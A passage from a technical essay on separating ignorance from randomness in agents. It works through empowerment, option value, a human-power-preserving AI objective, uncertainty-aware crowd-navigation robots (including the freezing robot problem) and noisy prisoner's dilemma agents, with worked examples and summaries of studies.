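An agent that has to learn its model might use Gaussian process regression, which gives every prediction a variance. Salge and colleagues point out that this variance is convenient to use as the noise in the capacity formula. But the variance also reflects a lack of data.

For example, suppose P is 15 and the arm's real noise has a variance of 1, which gives a capacity of 2 bits. The agent has not calibrated the arm, so every position is off by the same unknown amount, and the agent's uncertainty about this offset has a variance of 4. If the offset is treated as noise, N becomes 5 and the capacity falls to 1 bit. One precise measurement would restore most of the lost capacity, whereas an arm with a real noise variance of 5 would stay at 1 bit.

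Salge and colleagues recognize that uncertainty in the model lowers measured empowerment, but they leave open how to distinguish states that are truly random from states the agent does not yet know well. They suggest that empowerment could lead to exploration if the agent also modeled how exploring would change what it knows.

Most empowerment calculations are open-loop, meaning that the agent chooses a whole sequence of actions in advance and observes only the final state, so it can't use anything it learns along the way. With unlabeled buttons, the open-loop empowerment of two presses is still 0, because the lamp's final state depends on the second press and the agent must choose that press without knowing which button does what. If the agent can look at the lamp after the first press, it learns the wiring and can then choose the final state, which raises its empowerment to one bit. Salge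 and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but here all of the agent's control depends on it. The Bayes-adaptive driver similarly benefited from being able to leave a bad road.

### Giving unfamiliar states the highest value

Jung and colleagues reversed the effect of ignorance on the score. Their agent learns its model by Gaussian process regression while it acts, and adjusts the empowerment of each possible next state:

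Adjusted score = computed empowerment + u × (log N − computed empowerment)

N is the number of action sequences the agent considers, so empowerment can be at most log N. The weight u runs from 0, when the model's prediction is as certain as possible, to 1, when it is as uncertain as possible. For the lamp with unlabeled buttons, the computed empowerment is 0, log N is 1 bit and u is 1. The adjusted score is 1 bit, so the agent has a reason to press a button.

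One test of the method used a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy and then balance it upright. The empowerment agent reached the upright region after about 250 steps, within its first episode, and settled into steady behavior after three episodes. RMAX, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also treats unvisited states as attractive, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space. After learning, it did somewhat better than the empowerment agent on the cost function, which only RMAX was optimizing.

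The comparison shows that empowerment can guide exploration efficiently, but it doesn't show how much the adjustment contributed. The empowerment agent was not tested without the adjustment, and RMAX also had to learn the cost function and used a grid instead of Gaussian processes. The pendulum's motion was deterministic.

In a random world, the choice of u would matter much more. The variance of an ordinary Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters depends on where the agent has sampled, not on how widely the results scattered, so it falls even where outcomes are noisy. If a designer computed u from the total spread of outcomes, a lamp that lights at random would keep a high adjusted score forever, and the agent would keep pressing its buttons instead of avoiding them.

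As with the driver's shortcut, such trials make sense only if the agent can survive a bad one. The simulated pendulum could fall without damage, but an agent that gives unfamiliar states the highest possible value would walk off a nearby cliff to find out what it could do there.

### Subjective and objective empowerment

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, name the two quantities that the lamp example separates. Objective empowerment is the capacity under the environment's true transition probabilities, and subjective empowerment is the capacity under the agent's beliefs about them. They call what the agent can actually do true empowerment, but don't give a working definition of it. It is not quite the same as either of the other two, because an agent may not know how to use a button that works, or may be confident in a button that does nothing.

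In one example, an agent in a small maze can go left, go right or look at a cue. One side holds cheese and the other gives a shock, with equal probability of either arrangement, and the cue shows where the cheese is. Before the agent looks at the cue, it predicts the same outcomes for left and right, so it has only two distinguishable options and its empowerment is 1 bit. After it looks, all three actions have different known results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Going left or right is final, and empowerment is then 0 because the agent observes the same thing whatever it does next.

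Wilson and colleagues give the agent the true probabilities, including even odds for the cheese, and so treat subjective and objective empowerment as equal throughout. This counts the cheese's location as random. But the location is fixed when the maze is set up, and for someone who knows it, all three actions have different results from the start. On that reading, objective empowerment is 1.58 bits before the agent moves, and the missing 0.58 bits are due to ignorance. Even the "objective" value therefore depends on which facts the designer includes in the state of the world.

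Empowerment also depends on what the agent observes. In a common software version of the maze, the agent sees its own position as well as the cheese or shock. Each action then leads to different observations, and Wilson and colleagues note that empowerment is at its maximum from the first step, before the agent has looked at the cue. As with the color of the lamp, the agent is ignorant of something important but can still tell its actions apart by their results. Wilson and colleagues suggest computing empowerment only over the observations the agent has preferences about.

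Researchers already use learned estimates of empowerment to decide where an agent should explore. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate it from recorded trajectories and direct a new agent towards states with high values, which improved exploration in simulated goal-reaching tasks. They reason that states where an agent has little influence deserve less exploration. That is sensible if the estimate is low because the agent's actions have little effect there, but not if it is low because the records don't show what each action does, since the agent would then need to explore to find out.

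### The value of waiting for an answer

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can choose among, regardless of their value. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Two papers from 1974 established the idea for irreversible decisions: *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Claude Henry. Both showed that even a risk-neutral decision-maker has a reason to delay an irreversible step if useful information will arrive in the meantime.

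Suppose that developing a valley is worth 6, now or later, and cannot be undone. Preserving it will turn out to be worth 10 or 0, with even odds. Someone who has to decide now compares 6 with an average of 5 and develops the valley. If they can learn what preservation is worth before deciding, waiting is better, because they can preserve the valley if the value is 10 and develop it for 6 if the value is 0, for an average of 8. If they wait but learn nothing, they still develop the valley, so waiting is worth 6. The prospect of learning therefore adds 2 to the value of waiting, and this gain is called quasi-option value.

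A study is worth less if it can be wrong. If it identifies the true value with probability q, preserving the valley after a favorable report is worth 10q on average. This exceeds 6 only if q is above 60%, so a less accurate study would never change the decision and has no value. Above that threshold, waiting for the study is worth 3 + 5q, which rises from 6 to 8 as the study becomes perfect. Delay may also make development less valuable, but with a perfect study, waiting is still better as long as developing the valley later is worth more than 2.

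Chance that repeats creates no such value. If the preserved valley yielded 10 or 0 afresh every year, like the coin flips of action A, waiting would not help predict the next yield. Waiting helps only if the uncertainty is resolved before the choice, and this condition does not exactly match the line between ignorance and chance. If the valley's worth depends on whether a rare bird happens to return next spring, the uncertainty is due to chance, yet waiting until spring is worthwhile. Ignorance that nobody will resolve before the decision also gives no reason to wait.

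A penalty on uncertainty can push an agent towards an irreversible choice, because such choices often have predictable results. With a penalty of λ times the standard deviation, developing the valley now scores 6 and preserving it scores 5 − 5λ. If the agent does not consider waiting for the answer as a separate plan, the penalty only strengthens the case for developing at once. Waiting leads to 10 or 6, so it scores 8 − 2λ, the highest score for any λ below 1. Because waiting never yields less than the 6 from developing now, risk aversion gives no reason to reject it. At a λ above 1, the agent rejects it only because the formula also penalizes better-than-expected outcomes.

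Empowerment is 1 bit for an undeveloped valley, which leaves two results to choose from, and 0 bits for a developed one, which leaves a single result. The undeveloped valley keeps its 1 bit even if no information will ever arrive, so empowerment favors preservation where option value is zero. But empowerment falls when the agent doesn't know how to bring about a result, which may be when waiting to learn is worth the most.

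### Rewarding an AI system for preserving human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI system, which they call a robot, should maintain and increase the power of the people it affects. The robot does not try to learn what anyone wants. It considers many goals a person might have and estimates how likely the person would be to attain each one:

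Power = log₂ Σ (probability of attaining the goal)^ζ, summed over possible goals

The probability is discounted for delay and depends on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. The exponent ζ, which is greater than 1, makes reliable control count for more than unreliable control. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2. A person who can choose between two certain results has 1 bit of power. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), compares this with a choice between two coin tosses that lead to four different results. At ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so the person has 0 bits of power.

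For the lamp, with "on" and "off" as the possible goals, the measure gives these values:

| What the person has | Chance of getting the wanted result | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two labeled buttons | 100% for either goal | 1 |
| Two labeled buttons, 11% of presses misfire | 89% for either goal | 0.66 |
| No buttons, and a lamp that is always on | 100% for "on", 0% for "off" | 0 |
| Two unlabeled buttons | 50% for either goal | −1 |
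| A lamp that lights at random | 50% for either goal | −1 |

In an example from the 2025 paper, a robot can perform task A or task B, and a person has two buttons without knowing what they do. The objective treats the person's ignorance like a coin toss and puts their power at −1 bit. This is lower than the score for having no control, because the exponent penalizes unpredictable results on top of the lost choice. The penalty has a good effect when the robot knows something the person does not, because it gives the robot a reason to remove the ignorance. Here, labeling the buttons and committing to the labels could raise the person's power to as much as 1 bit.

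### A person whose abilities the robot does not know

The robot may also be ignorant about the person. The 2026 objective uses a single set of transition probabilities and a single model of human behavior. Heitzig and Potham do not examine what happens when these are averages over several possibilities, so the rest of this example is an inference from their formulas.

Suppose the robot can give a newcomer one of two control panels. The simple panel offers two results, and the newcomer can certainly use it, which gives them 1 bit of power. The advanced panel offers four results. A skilled newcomer gets the result they want every time and has 2 bits of power. An unskilled newcomer presses buttons at random, gets the result they want a quarter of the time, and has −2 bits. The robot considers the newcomer equally likely to be skilled or unskilled.

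If the designer averages over skill in the model of human behavior, the newcomer gets the wanted result from the advanced panel with probability 0.625. The power is then log₂(4 × 0.625²), or 0.64 bits, so the robot offers the simple panel. It would compute the same value for someone with a tremor who is known to press the right button 62.5% of the time. The simple panel is always the right choice for the person with the tremor, but a skilled newcomer loses one bit of power every day they are given it. The robot never sees the evidence that would correct its estimate of the newcomer.

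The designer could instead make skill a hidden part of the state of the world, which a version of the objective in the 2025 paper allows. For one person, with the remaining parameters set to 1, the robot then minimizes the expected sum over time of a daily penalty, equal to 1 divided by the total inside the logarithm. The penalty is 0.5 for the simple panel. For the advanced panel it is 0.25 if the person is skilled and 4 if not, an average of 2.125, which is equivalent to −1.1 bits. For a single day, this objective weighs even more heavily against offering the advanced panel.

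But a robot that models skill separately from behavior can plan to find out whether the person is skilled. Suppose one day with the advanced panel reveals this, and the robot then provides the panel that is better for that person. The average daily cost falls from 0.5 to 0.375 after the first day. Without discounting, the trial is worthwhile if the person stays for at least 15 days. A robot that averages skill into its model of behavior has no reason to run a trial, however long the person stays, because it treats each day as an independent draw.

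Heitzig and Potham include a further parameter, ρ, to give the robot an incentive to reduce uncertainty, but in this example it has the opposite effect. Raising ρ from 1 to 2 makes the robot more averse to the chance of a bad first day, and the trial is now worthwhile only if the person stays for at least 22 days. The parameter applies to the total spread of possible futures, so it discourages a risky experiment even when that experiment would remove most of the uncertainty.

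The design also favors a trial because the robot does not always take the action with the best score. Heitzig and Potham say in the 2025 paper that this leaves room for exploration that could improve the robot's world model. With the setting they used in a simulation, a robot that averaged over skill and looked one day ahead would offer the advanced panel on about 23% of days, while one that treated skill as a hidden state but did not plan to learn would offer it on fewer than 0.1%. Their simulation did not include uncertainty about the person's abilities. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way.

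Too much confidence in the person is also harmful. An unskilled person with the advanced panel has less power than someone with no choice at all. Heitzig and Potham warn that an inaccurate model of human behavior could lead the robot into "wishful thinking".

Even a willing robot might find it hard to learn who is skilled. Since it has no beliefs about what the person wants, it cannot tell whether a press produced the intended result. If every goal is equally likely, the person's first press is equally likely to land on any of the four buttons, whether or not they are skilled. The robot would need some other sign, such as the person trying again after an unwanted result, or it could ask the person to produce a particular result. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course in which the robot gradually forms beliefs about people's goals. That would also let it learn about their abilities by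 watching them.

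## Robots that keep away from unfamiliar pedestrians

A delivery or cleaning robot moves among people it has never met. It forecasts where each person will walk and plans a path around them, and many designs leave more room around people whose movements are hard to predict. A forecast can be poor because the person might turn either way, or because the robot has little data on people who move as that person does. In a crowd, it can also be poor because the model ignores how people respond to the robot.

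### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot" problem. When a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. Usually there is a safe path that the planner failed to find.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) examines forecasts that widen with time. A common method, the Kalman filter, assumes that each person walks at a constant velocity apart from small random changes. Each new observation narrows the forecast. But the robot must plan several seconds ahead, and it has no observations of that period yet. Its uncertainty about each person therefore grows the further ahead it forecasts, until the forecasts leave no clear path.

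For example, suppose two people walk side by side, 3 meters apart, towards a robot that is trying to pass between them. If each drifts sideways by an independent random amount every second, with a standard deviation of 0.3 meters, the regions that contain them with 95% probability meet after about 6.5 seconds. If each instead drifts at an unknown steady speed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 meters per second, the regions meet after about 2.5 seconds. Watching the two people for a moment would remove most of the uncertainty about a steady drift but would not help predict a random one. A planner that uses only the combined spread cannot determine whether another observation would reopen the gap.

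Trautman describes an earlier planner by Du Toit and Burdick that keeps each forecast as narrow as the sensor noise. They reason that the robot will observe people again and replan before it reaches them. This works well if the crowd is sparse.

### Why perfect forecasts are not enough

Narrower forecasts do not solve the problem in a dense crowd. To show this, Trautman supposes that the planner knows exactly where every person will be at every moment. The cost the planner assigns to a path then depends only on the path's length and how it fits among these fixed trajectories. As more people enter the same area, their trajectories fill the floor, and the cost of even the best path rises without limit. Uncertainty raises the cost further because it spreads each person's predicted position over more of the floor.

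These forecasts are perfect only in a limited sense, because they treat each person's path as fixed whatever the robot does. People walking shoulder to shoulder often let someone through, but a planner with fixed forecasts treats the group as impassable and goes around it. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, a robot that planned this way hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

Leaving out a pedestrian's response to the robot can make predictable behavior look random. Suppose a person who meets the robot in a corridor always steps half a meter to the side opposite the robot's, and the robot takes each side equally often. A model that ignores the robot's movement would predict steps to the left and right with equal probability, a variance of 0.25 square meters. More recordings would not reduce this variance, and the members of an ensemble trained on them would all predict even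 odds, so the decomposition would label all of the variance aleatoric. Adding the robot's movement to the model's inputs would reduce it to zero, much as a camera did for the agent with a lamp beside action A.

Trautman's solution is to forecast the robot and the people together. His model starts with a separate forecast for each and multiplies them by a factor that makes near-collisions unlikely. For two walkers a distance d apart, the factor is

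1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where h sets how much room they need. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two would occupy the same spot, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. The most probable joint outcome is therefore one in which everyone gives way a little, and the robot follows its own part of it. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people will always yield to the robot, which could make it dangerously aggressive. If someone does not make room, the robot's observations of that person eventually outweigh its expectation of cooperation, and it goes around them.

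Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a busy cafeteria at Caltech, with overhead cameras tracking the diners. At densities near one person per square meter, the full version of the cooperative planner performed about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A planner that only reacted to people nearby was inadequate above 0.55 people per square meter.

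Overcaution also occurs in sparser crowds. In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) cite a threefold drop in performance between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square meter. They attribute the drop to robots misjudging how willing people are to make room, especially by assuming this willingness stays constant as two walkers approach each other. Their own evidence is a single simulated encounter in a doorway. In *Move Beyond Trajectories*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2021) introduced a planner that updates its estimate of each person's willingness during the encounter. It represents this willingness by the spread of paths the person might take, so a wide spread means the person is flexible. A robot penalized for total uncertainty would treat that flexibility as a danger.

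Robots still freeze, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies worst-case planning as a known cause in dense crowds. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that planners trained by reinforcement learning often freeze too.

### Giving unfamiliar pedestrians a wider berth

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, designed a robot to keep away from pedestrians unlike those in its training data. Five neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the robot's experience, predict the probability of a collision for each of eleven possible headings. Each network makes twenty predictions per heading, with a different random set of its units switched off each time, a technique known as dropout. The robot then chooses the heading with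 the lowest cost:

Cost = 200 × variance of the predictions + 25 × average predicted collision probability + 2 × time to goal

The variance term measures a form of disagreement among an ensemble of networks, so it penalizes ignorance. Lütjens and colleagues treat the chance that a pedestrian will turn left or right as a separate kind of uncertainty, which the networks average out. During training, the weight on the variance starts at −50,000 and rises to 200, so the robot first seeks out uncertain actions and later avoids them.

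The final weights penalize ignorance very heavily. If half of the predictions for a heading are 0 and half are 1, the variance is 0.25 and the first two terms add up to 62.5. For a certain collision, they add up to only 25. With equal times to the goal and no third option, the robot would choose the certain collision. When Lütjens and colleagues hid the obstacle's position, the variance averaged about 0.22 per heading, so values near 0.25 do occur.

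Lütjens and colleagues tested the robot in simulation with four kinds of sensor fault that were absent from training. The variance, summed over the eleven headings, rose from 0.36 under normal conditions to between 0.82 and 2.41. With noisy observations, hidden positions or hidden velocities, the robot collided less often than one trained without the variance penalty. When observations dropped out at random, the two collided about equally often, but the robot without the penalty took longer to reach its goal. They did not otherwise measure how keeping farther from pedestrians affected travel time.

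These tests show caution about faulty sensors, not unusual people. In another test, Lütjens and colleagues trained the robot with cooperative pedestrians and then had it meet uncooperative ones. Its uncertainty did not rise significantly, so nothing prompted it to give extra room to people who would not move aside. The researchers suggest that cooperative pedestrians also walk straight when far away, so the uncooperative ones may have resembled the training data. Dropout is also known to underestimate uncertainty, which could also explain the result.

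### Estimating the two uncertainties separately

*Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues, 2024) estimates both kinds of uncertainty in the robot's own decisions. Its policy outputs an average and a variance for the robot's speed and change of heading. The method obtains twenty outputs for the same situation, either by dropout or from twenty separately trained networks, and splits the total variance into its two parts by the law of total variance.

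The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty applies to the robot's actions, not the pedestrian's. The aleatoric estimate measures the randomness in the policy's own actions, which an extra training term pushes towards zero. It may therefore be a poor measure of how unpredictable people are.

Flögel and colleagues trained the policy to swap places with one simulated person, then added four kinds of disturbance. They expected noise in the robot's observations or movements to raise the aleatoric uncertainty estimate, and faster or additional people to raise the epistemic one. The table shows how much each estimate for heading grew per unit of disturbance, relative to its undisturbed level. The units differ between disturbances, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

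| Disturbance | Epistemic, dropout | Aleatoric, dropout | Epistemic, ensemble | Aleatoric, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 2.00 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Noisy movements | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Faster people | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| More people | 1.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

With dropout, the epistemic estimate grew more than the aleatoric one under every disturbance, including pure noise. Flögel and colleagues explain that the policy had trained in such a simple setting that every disturbance was also unfamiliar. They still conclude that dropout separates the two kinds of uncertainty better than the ensemble, whose epistemic estimate was always high. The relative growth in the table supports this less clearly, because the ensemble's heading estimates follow the expected pattern for noise and for additional people, though its speed estimates do not.

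When the robot is uncertain, close to a person and still approaching, it switches from its learned social behavior to ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance method, and treats people as 1.5 times their actual size. With dropout, switching prevented 100% of collisions under noisy observations, 81% with more people, 56% with faster people and 6% with noisy movements. With the ensemble, the figures were 79%, 59%, 16% and 0%, respectively. Switching probably did little against noisy movements because the noise disturbed the evasive maneuvers too.

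The switch depends on the epistemic heading estimate or on a second signal that does not separate ignorance from chance, and it does not use the aleatoric estimate. Flögel and colleagues did not compare it with a switch based on total uncertainty, so the results support having a cautious fallback but do not show that separating the uncertainties helped. The researchers set the thresholds by hand after studying how the estimates responded to the disturbances.

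The fallback relies on cooperation, because ORCA assumes that both sides will share the work of avoiding a collision. Sun, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation*, tested ORCA in simulated crowds without fixed obstacles. It reached the goal in 72% of runs when people reacted to the robot and in 50% when they ignored it. Their own planner, which rejects possible next positions if its networks give conflicting estimates of the risk there or if any network predicts too high a CVaR, succeeded in 98% of runs when people reacted and 81% when they did not. The comparison shows how much even a cautious robot depends on people making room, though it does not isolate the effect of either filter.

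### Safety margins based on past errors

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that keeps a safety margin around each predicted pedestrian position and adjusts it according to how accurate its recent forecasts were. The robot does not need to know why a forecast is uncertain. Suppose the margin should cover 90% of errors and the step size is 0.1 meters. Each error larger than the margin increases it by 0.09 meters, and each smaller error reduces it by 0.01 meters, so the changes balance when one error in ten is larger than the margin. This is a form of conformal prediction, which sets error margins from observed errors without assuming that they follow a particular distribution.

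The policy receives the margins as an input, and training limits how far the robot may intrude into them. Yao and colleagues compared this full method with two other versions, one with the margins but no limit and one with neither. They trained all three among 20 simulated people and then changed how the people behaved. The table shows the full method's extra travel time relative to the version with neither.

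| Test | Collisions, neither | Collisions, margins only | Collisions, full method | Extra travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same behavior as in training | 7.3% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 36% |
| A fifth of people may rush | 25.8% | 23.0% | 12.8% | 38% |
| Different model of walking | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 47% |
| People walk in groups | 28.9% | 16.9% | 5.7% | 36% |

The full method reached its goal in 96.9% of runs under familiar conditions. Most of its improvement over the version with neither component came from the limit on intrusions, which also caused most of the extra travel time. The robot seldom froze, since the full method ran out of time in at most 0.2% of runs. But 20 people in a 12-by-12-meter area is only about 0.14 people per square meter, far below the density in the cafeteria. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report tests at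 densities outside the range used in development.

The margin measures total error. Suppose the robot always predicts that a person pushing a cart will be 0.6 meters farther along than they turn out to be. The margin settles near 0.6 meters, although correcting the forecast would make it almost unnecessary. Someone who moves erratically enough that one error in ten exceeds 0.6 meters gets the same margin, and no correction to the forecast would reduce it. The same margin may suit both people for the robot's next step, but the difference matters to a designer deciding whether to collect more data on people with carts.

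Margins can also bring back the freezing problem. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoCoNav* that a planner that must never enter conservative margins may find no path at all. Their planner first looks for a path that may enter the margins with a penalty, then checks that path and an emergency maneuver against the margins before the robot moves.

### When keeping away is worth the cost

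A robot can be right to keep away from an unfamiliar pedestrian even if nearly all such pedestrians are harmless. Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a detour. A detour is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%, the robot would need about 3,000 close passes without a collision, and it has no such record with an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian. For a single encounter, it hardly matters whether the risk comes from ignorance or chance.

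This argument assumes that the detour is safe and that only the robot is worse off for taking it. Trautman warns that highly evasive paths can be more dangerous than inefficient ones, and Lütjens and colleagues point out that slowing or stopping is not always safe either. Caution can also keep the robot from finishing its task. In real indoor tests, the robot in *CoopUQ* (2026) succeeded in 100% of runs with one pedestrian, 94% with two and 88% with three. When it ran out of time, this was mainly because it slowed down or moved back and forth to stay safe.

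A sidewalk robot's caution may put other people at risk. Carnegie Mellon University's *Robots Could Clear Snow, Assist at Crosswalks, Monitor Sidewalks for Traffic* (2024) notes that a robot can block the only safe path for someone with a mobility disability. Girma's *The robots occupying our sidewalks* recounts how Emily Ackerman, who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street when she found a delivery robot blocking the curb cut she needed. She had to force her chair over the curb beside it to get out of the road. Whatever the reason that robot was waiting, one that stops whenever it is unsure could cause the same danger. According to Policy Options, a five-day study on a university campus in 2021 recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots, most of them the robots' fault. More caution might have prevented some of these.

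The effect on comfort is also mixed. With the full method, Yao and colleagues' robot spent 2.7% of its time in the way of people's future movements, compared with 10.6% without margins or a limit on intrusions. Most people would presumably welcome the extra space, but someone might feel differently if the robot conspicuously avoided them while passing close to everyone else. These distance measurements don't capture that reaction.

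Keeping away also limits what the robot can learn. Unlike an agent that must try action B to learn its reward, a robot can learn how fast people walk and how sharply they turn by watching from across the room. But it cannot learn from that distance how they respond when it comes close, which is the information a cooperative planner needs. It will also never accumulate the 3,000 close passes that would justify keeping less distance. Designers could fill the gap with supervised trials, or with approaches slow enough that a collision would be mild.

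### Wheelchair users and other unusual walkers

A robot that keeps away from unfamiliar movement might treat wheelchair users or people with an unusual gait differently from other pedestrians. None of the navigation studies described here measured whether this happens, though *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) warns that a robot guiding someone with limited mobility could cause distress, overexertion or accidents if it does not adapt to them.

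The existing results do not show which way a difference would go. The networks of Lütjens and colleagues receive only a pedestrian's position, velocity and radius, so they cannot recognize a wheelchair. Someone rolling steadily in a straight line may be easier to predict than someone on foot. Uncooperative walkers did not clearly raise the robot's uncertainty, so other people who seem unusual to a designer may not raise it either. The robot might then give too little room to someone who cannot step aside quickly.

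A direct test would compare how much room the robot leaves wheelchair users and walkers on the same routes, and how long each person has to wait. *Integrating Urban Accessibility Into Human Robot Interaction Evaluation* (2024) describes a simulated sidewalk with a wheelchair user and a robot, which researchers could use to stage such encounters. Human operators controlled both, so the study did not test how an autonomous robot would behave.

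## Cooperating with a partner whose intentions are unknown

A robot that expects pedestrians to make room relies on their willingness to cooperate. Researchers study such reliance with simple games in which each player's payoff depends on what both players do. A partner who makes a harmful move may be hostile, or may have meant to cooperate and slipped. Slips are aleatoric, while the observer's uncertainty about the partner's intentions is epistemic.

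### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table gives the player's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player does better by defecting whatever the partner does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game repeats, cooperating can benefit a player because the partner may cooperate in return later.

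In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Player hunts hare | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, the best reply to a cooperative partner is to cooperate. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), players in this game defect out of fear that their partner will not cooperate, while players in the prisoner's dilemma defect out of both fear and greed.

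### Telling a slip from hostility

Suppose a player is 80% sure that a new partner is cooperative, meaning that the partner always intends to cooperate. Otherwise the partner is hostile and always intends to defect. Either kind does the opposite of what it intends 10% of the time. If the partner defects in the first round, Bayes' rule gives

P(cooperative | defection) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

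A cooperative move is nine times as likely from a cooperative partner as from a hostile one, so each one multiplies the odds that the partner is cooperative by nine. One cooperative move brings the belief back to 0.80, and a second raises it to 0.97. The last two columns of the table split the variance of the partner's next move, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0.

| Partner's moves so far | Belief that partner is cooperative | Chance of cooperation next | Variance from ignorance | Variance from slips |
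|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Defects | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Defects, cooperates | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Defects, cooperates twice | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

An agent that keeps no belief about intent cannot recover this way. If it assumes the partner cooperates at random with a fixed 74% probability, its forecast stays the same however many times the partner defects. If it assumes every defection is deliberate, it permanently rules out a cooperative partner after the first one. An agent that reacts only to the last round responds to a single accidental defection the same way it responds to the tenth defection in a row.

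People use the distinction when they can. In *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), people played repeated games in which moves sometimes went wrong but each player could see what the other had intended. Most players responded only to intentions. Removing their ignorance of those intentions was enough to bring cooperation to levels similar to those in games without slips, even though the slips remained.

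The same reasoning applies to reputations. In *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) point out that errors can lead a group to punish cooperators and reward defectors. They suggest that observers weigh the error rates and the share of good people in the population before judging anyone.

### Two agents in a noisy prisoner's dilemma

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) compares two learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Every intended move has the same probability of flipping, between 0% and 25%. The merging agent treats both players' executed moves as the state of the world. The separating agent treats the intended moves as a hidden state and the executed moves as noisy evidence about it. Both agents count how the partner has responded to each situation and use the counts to plan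 several rounds ahead.

Both agents use active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent values an action for its expected payoff and for the information it should provide. Neither agent penalizes uncertainty. The merging agent treats slips as uncertainty that exploration might remove, so it keeps exploring and is slow to settle on a policy.

The table shows how each agent performed against a copy of itself. Scores are in points per round, and the cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which both players actually cooperated.

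| Slip rate | Score, merging | Score, separating | Cooperation, merging | Cooperation, separating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.85 | 2.85 | 92% | 92% |
| 5% | 2.66 | 2.80 | 64% | 82% |
| 10% | 2.61 | 2.76 | 57% | 74% |
| 15% | 2.51 | 2.36 | 46% | 37% |
| 20% | 2.28 | 1.89 | 33% | 13% |
| 25% | 1.93 | 1.93 | 15% | 14% |

These figures are averages over five tuning runs of 1,000 rounds. In the main experiment, which used 30 runs of 5,000 rounds, the separating agent's cooperation rate was 80% with 5% slips, 60% with 10% and 25% with 15%. The two agents were about level at 10% slips.

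The separating agent does better when slips are rare, but its performance collapses when they are common. By Bayes' rule, a player attributes a single defection to a slip only if its prior probability that the partner meant to cooperate was higher than 1 minus the slip rate. In the earlier example, the prior of 0.8 fell short of the required 0.9. After 500 rounds, the agents' estimate that a partner would intend to cooperate after mutual cooperation was just above the threshold with 5% slips (0.954 against 0.95) and 10% slips (0.907 against 0.90), but well below it with 15% slips (0.761 against 0.85).

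An agent below that level retaliates on purpose. Its partner correctly recognizes the hostility and retaliates too, which lowers both agents' estimates further. Because the agents plan five rounds ahead, Mahadew and Shock also calculated the probability that cooperative intent would last for all five. It fell from 0.61 at a 10% slip rate to 0.26 at 15%. The agents could still tell slips from sustained hostility very reliably, so the collapse comes from two agents making each other hostile rather than from confusion about what a move meant.

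The agents' initial assumptions can prevent this spiral. Mahadew and Shock started the separating agents with the assumption that partners return cooperation. With a 15% slip rate, their cooperation rate was 71%, compared with 26% for agents that started with no particular expectation. The 71% rate is close to the maximum, because even two players who always intend to cooperate would both succeed in only 0.85², or 72%, of rounds.

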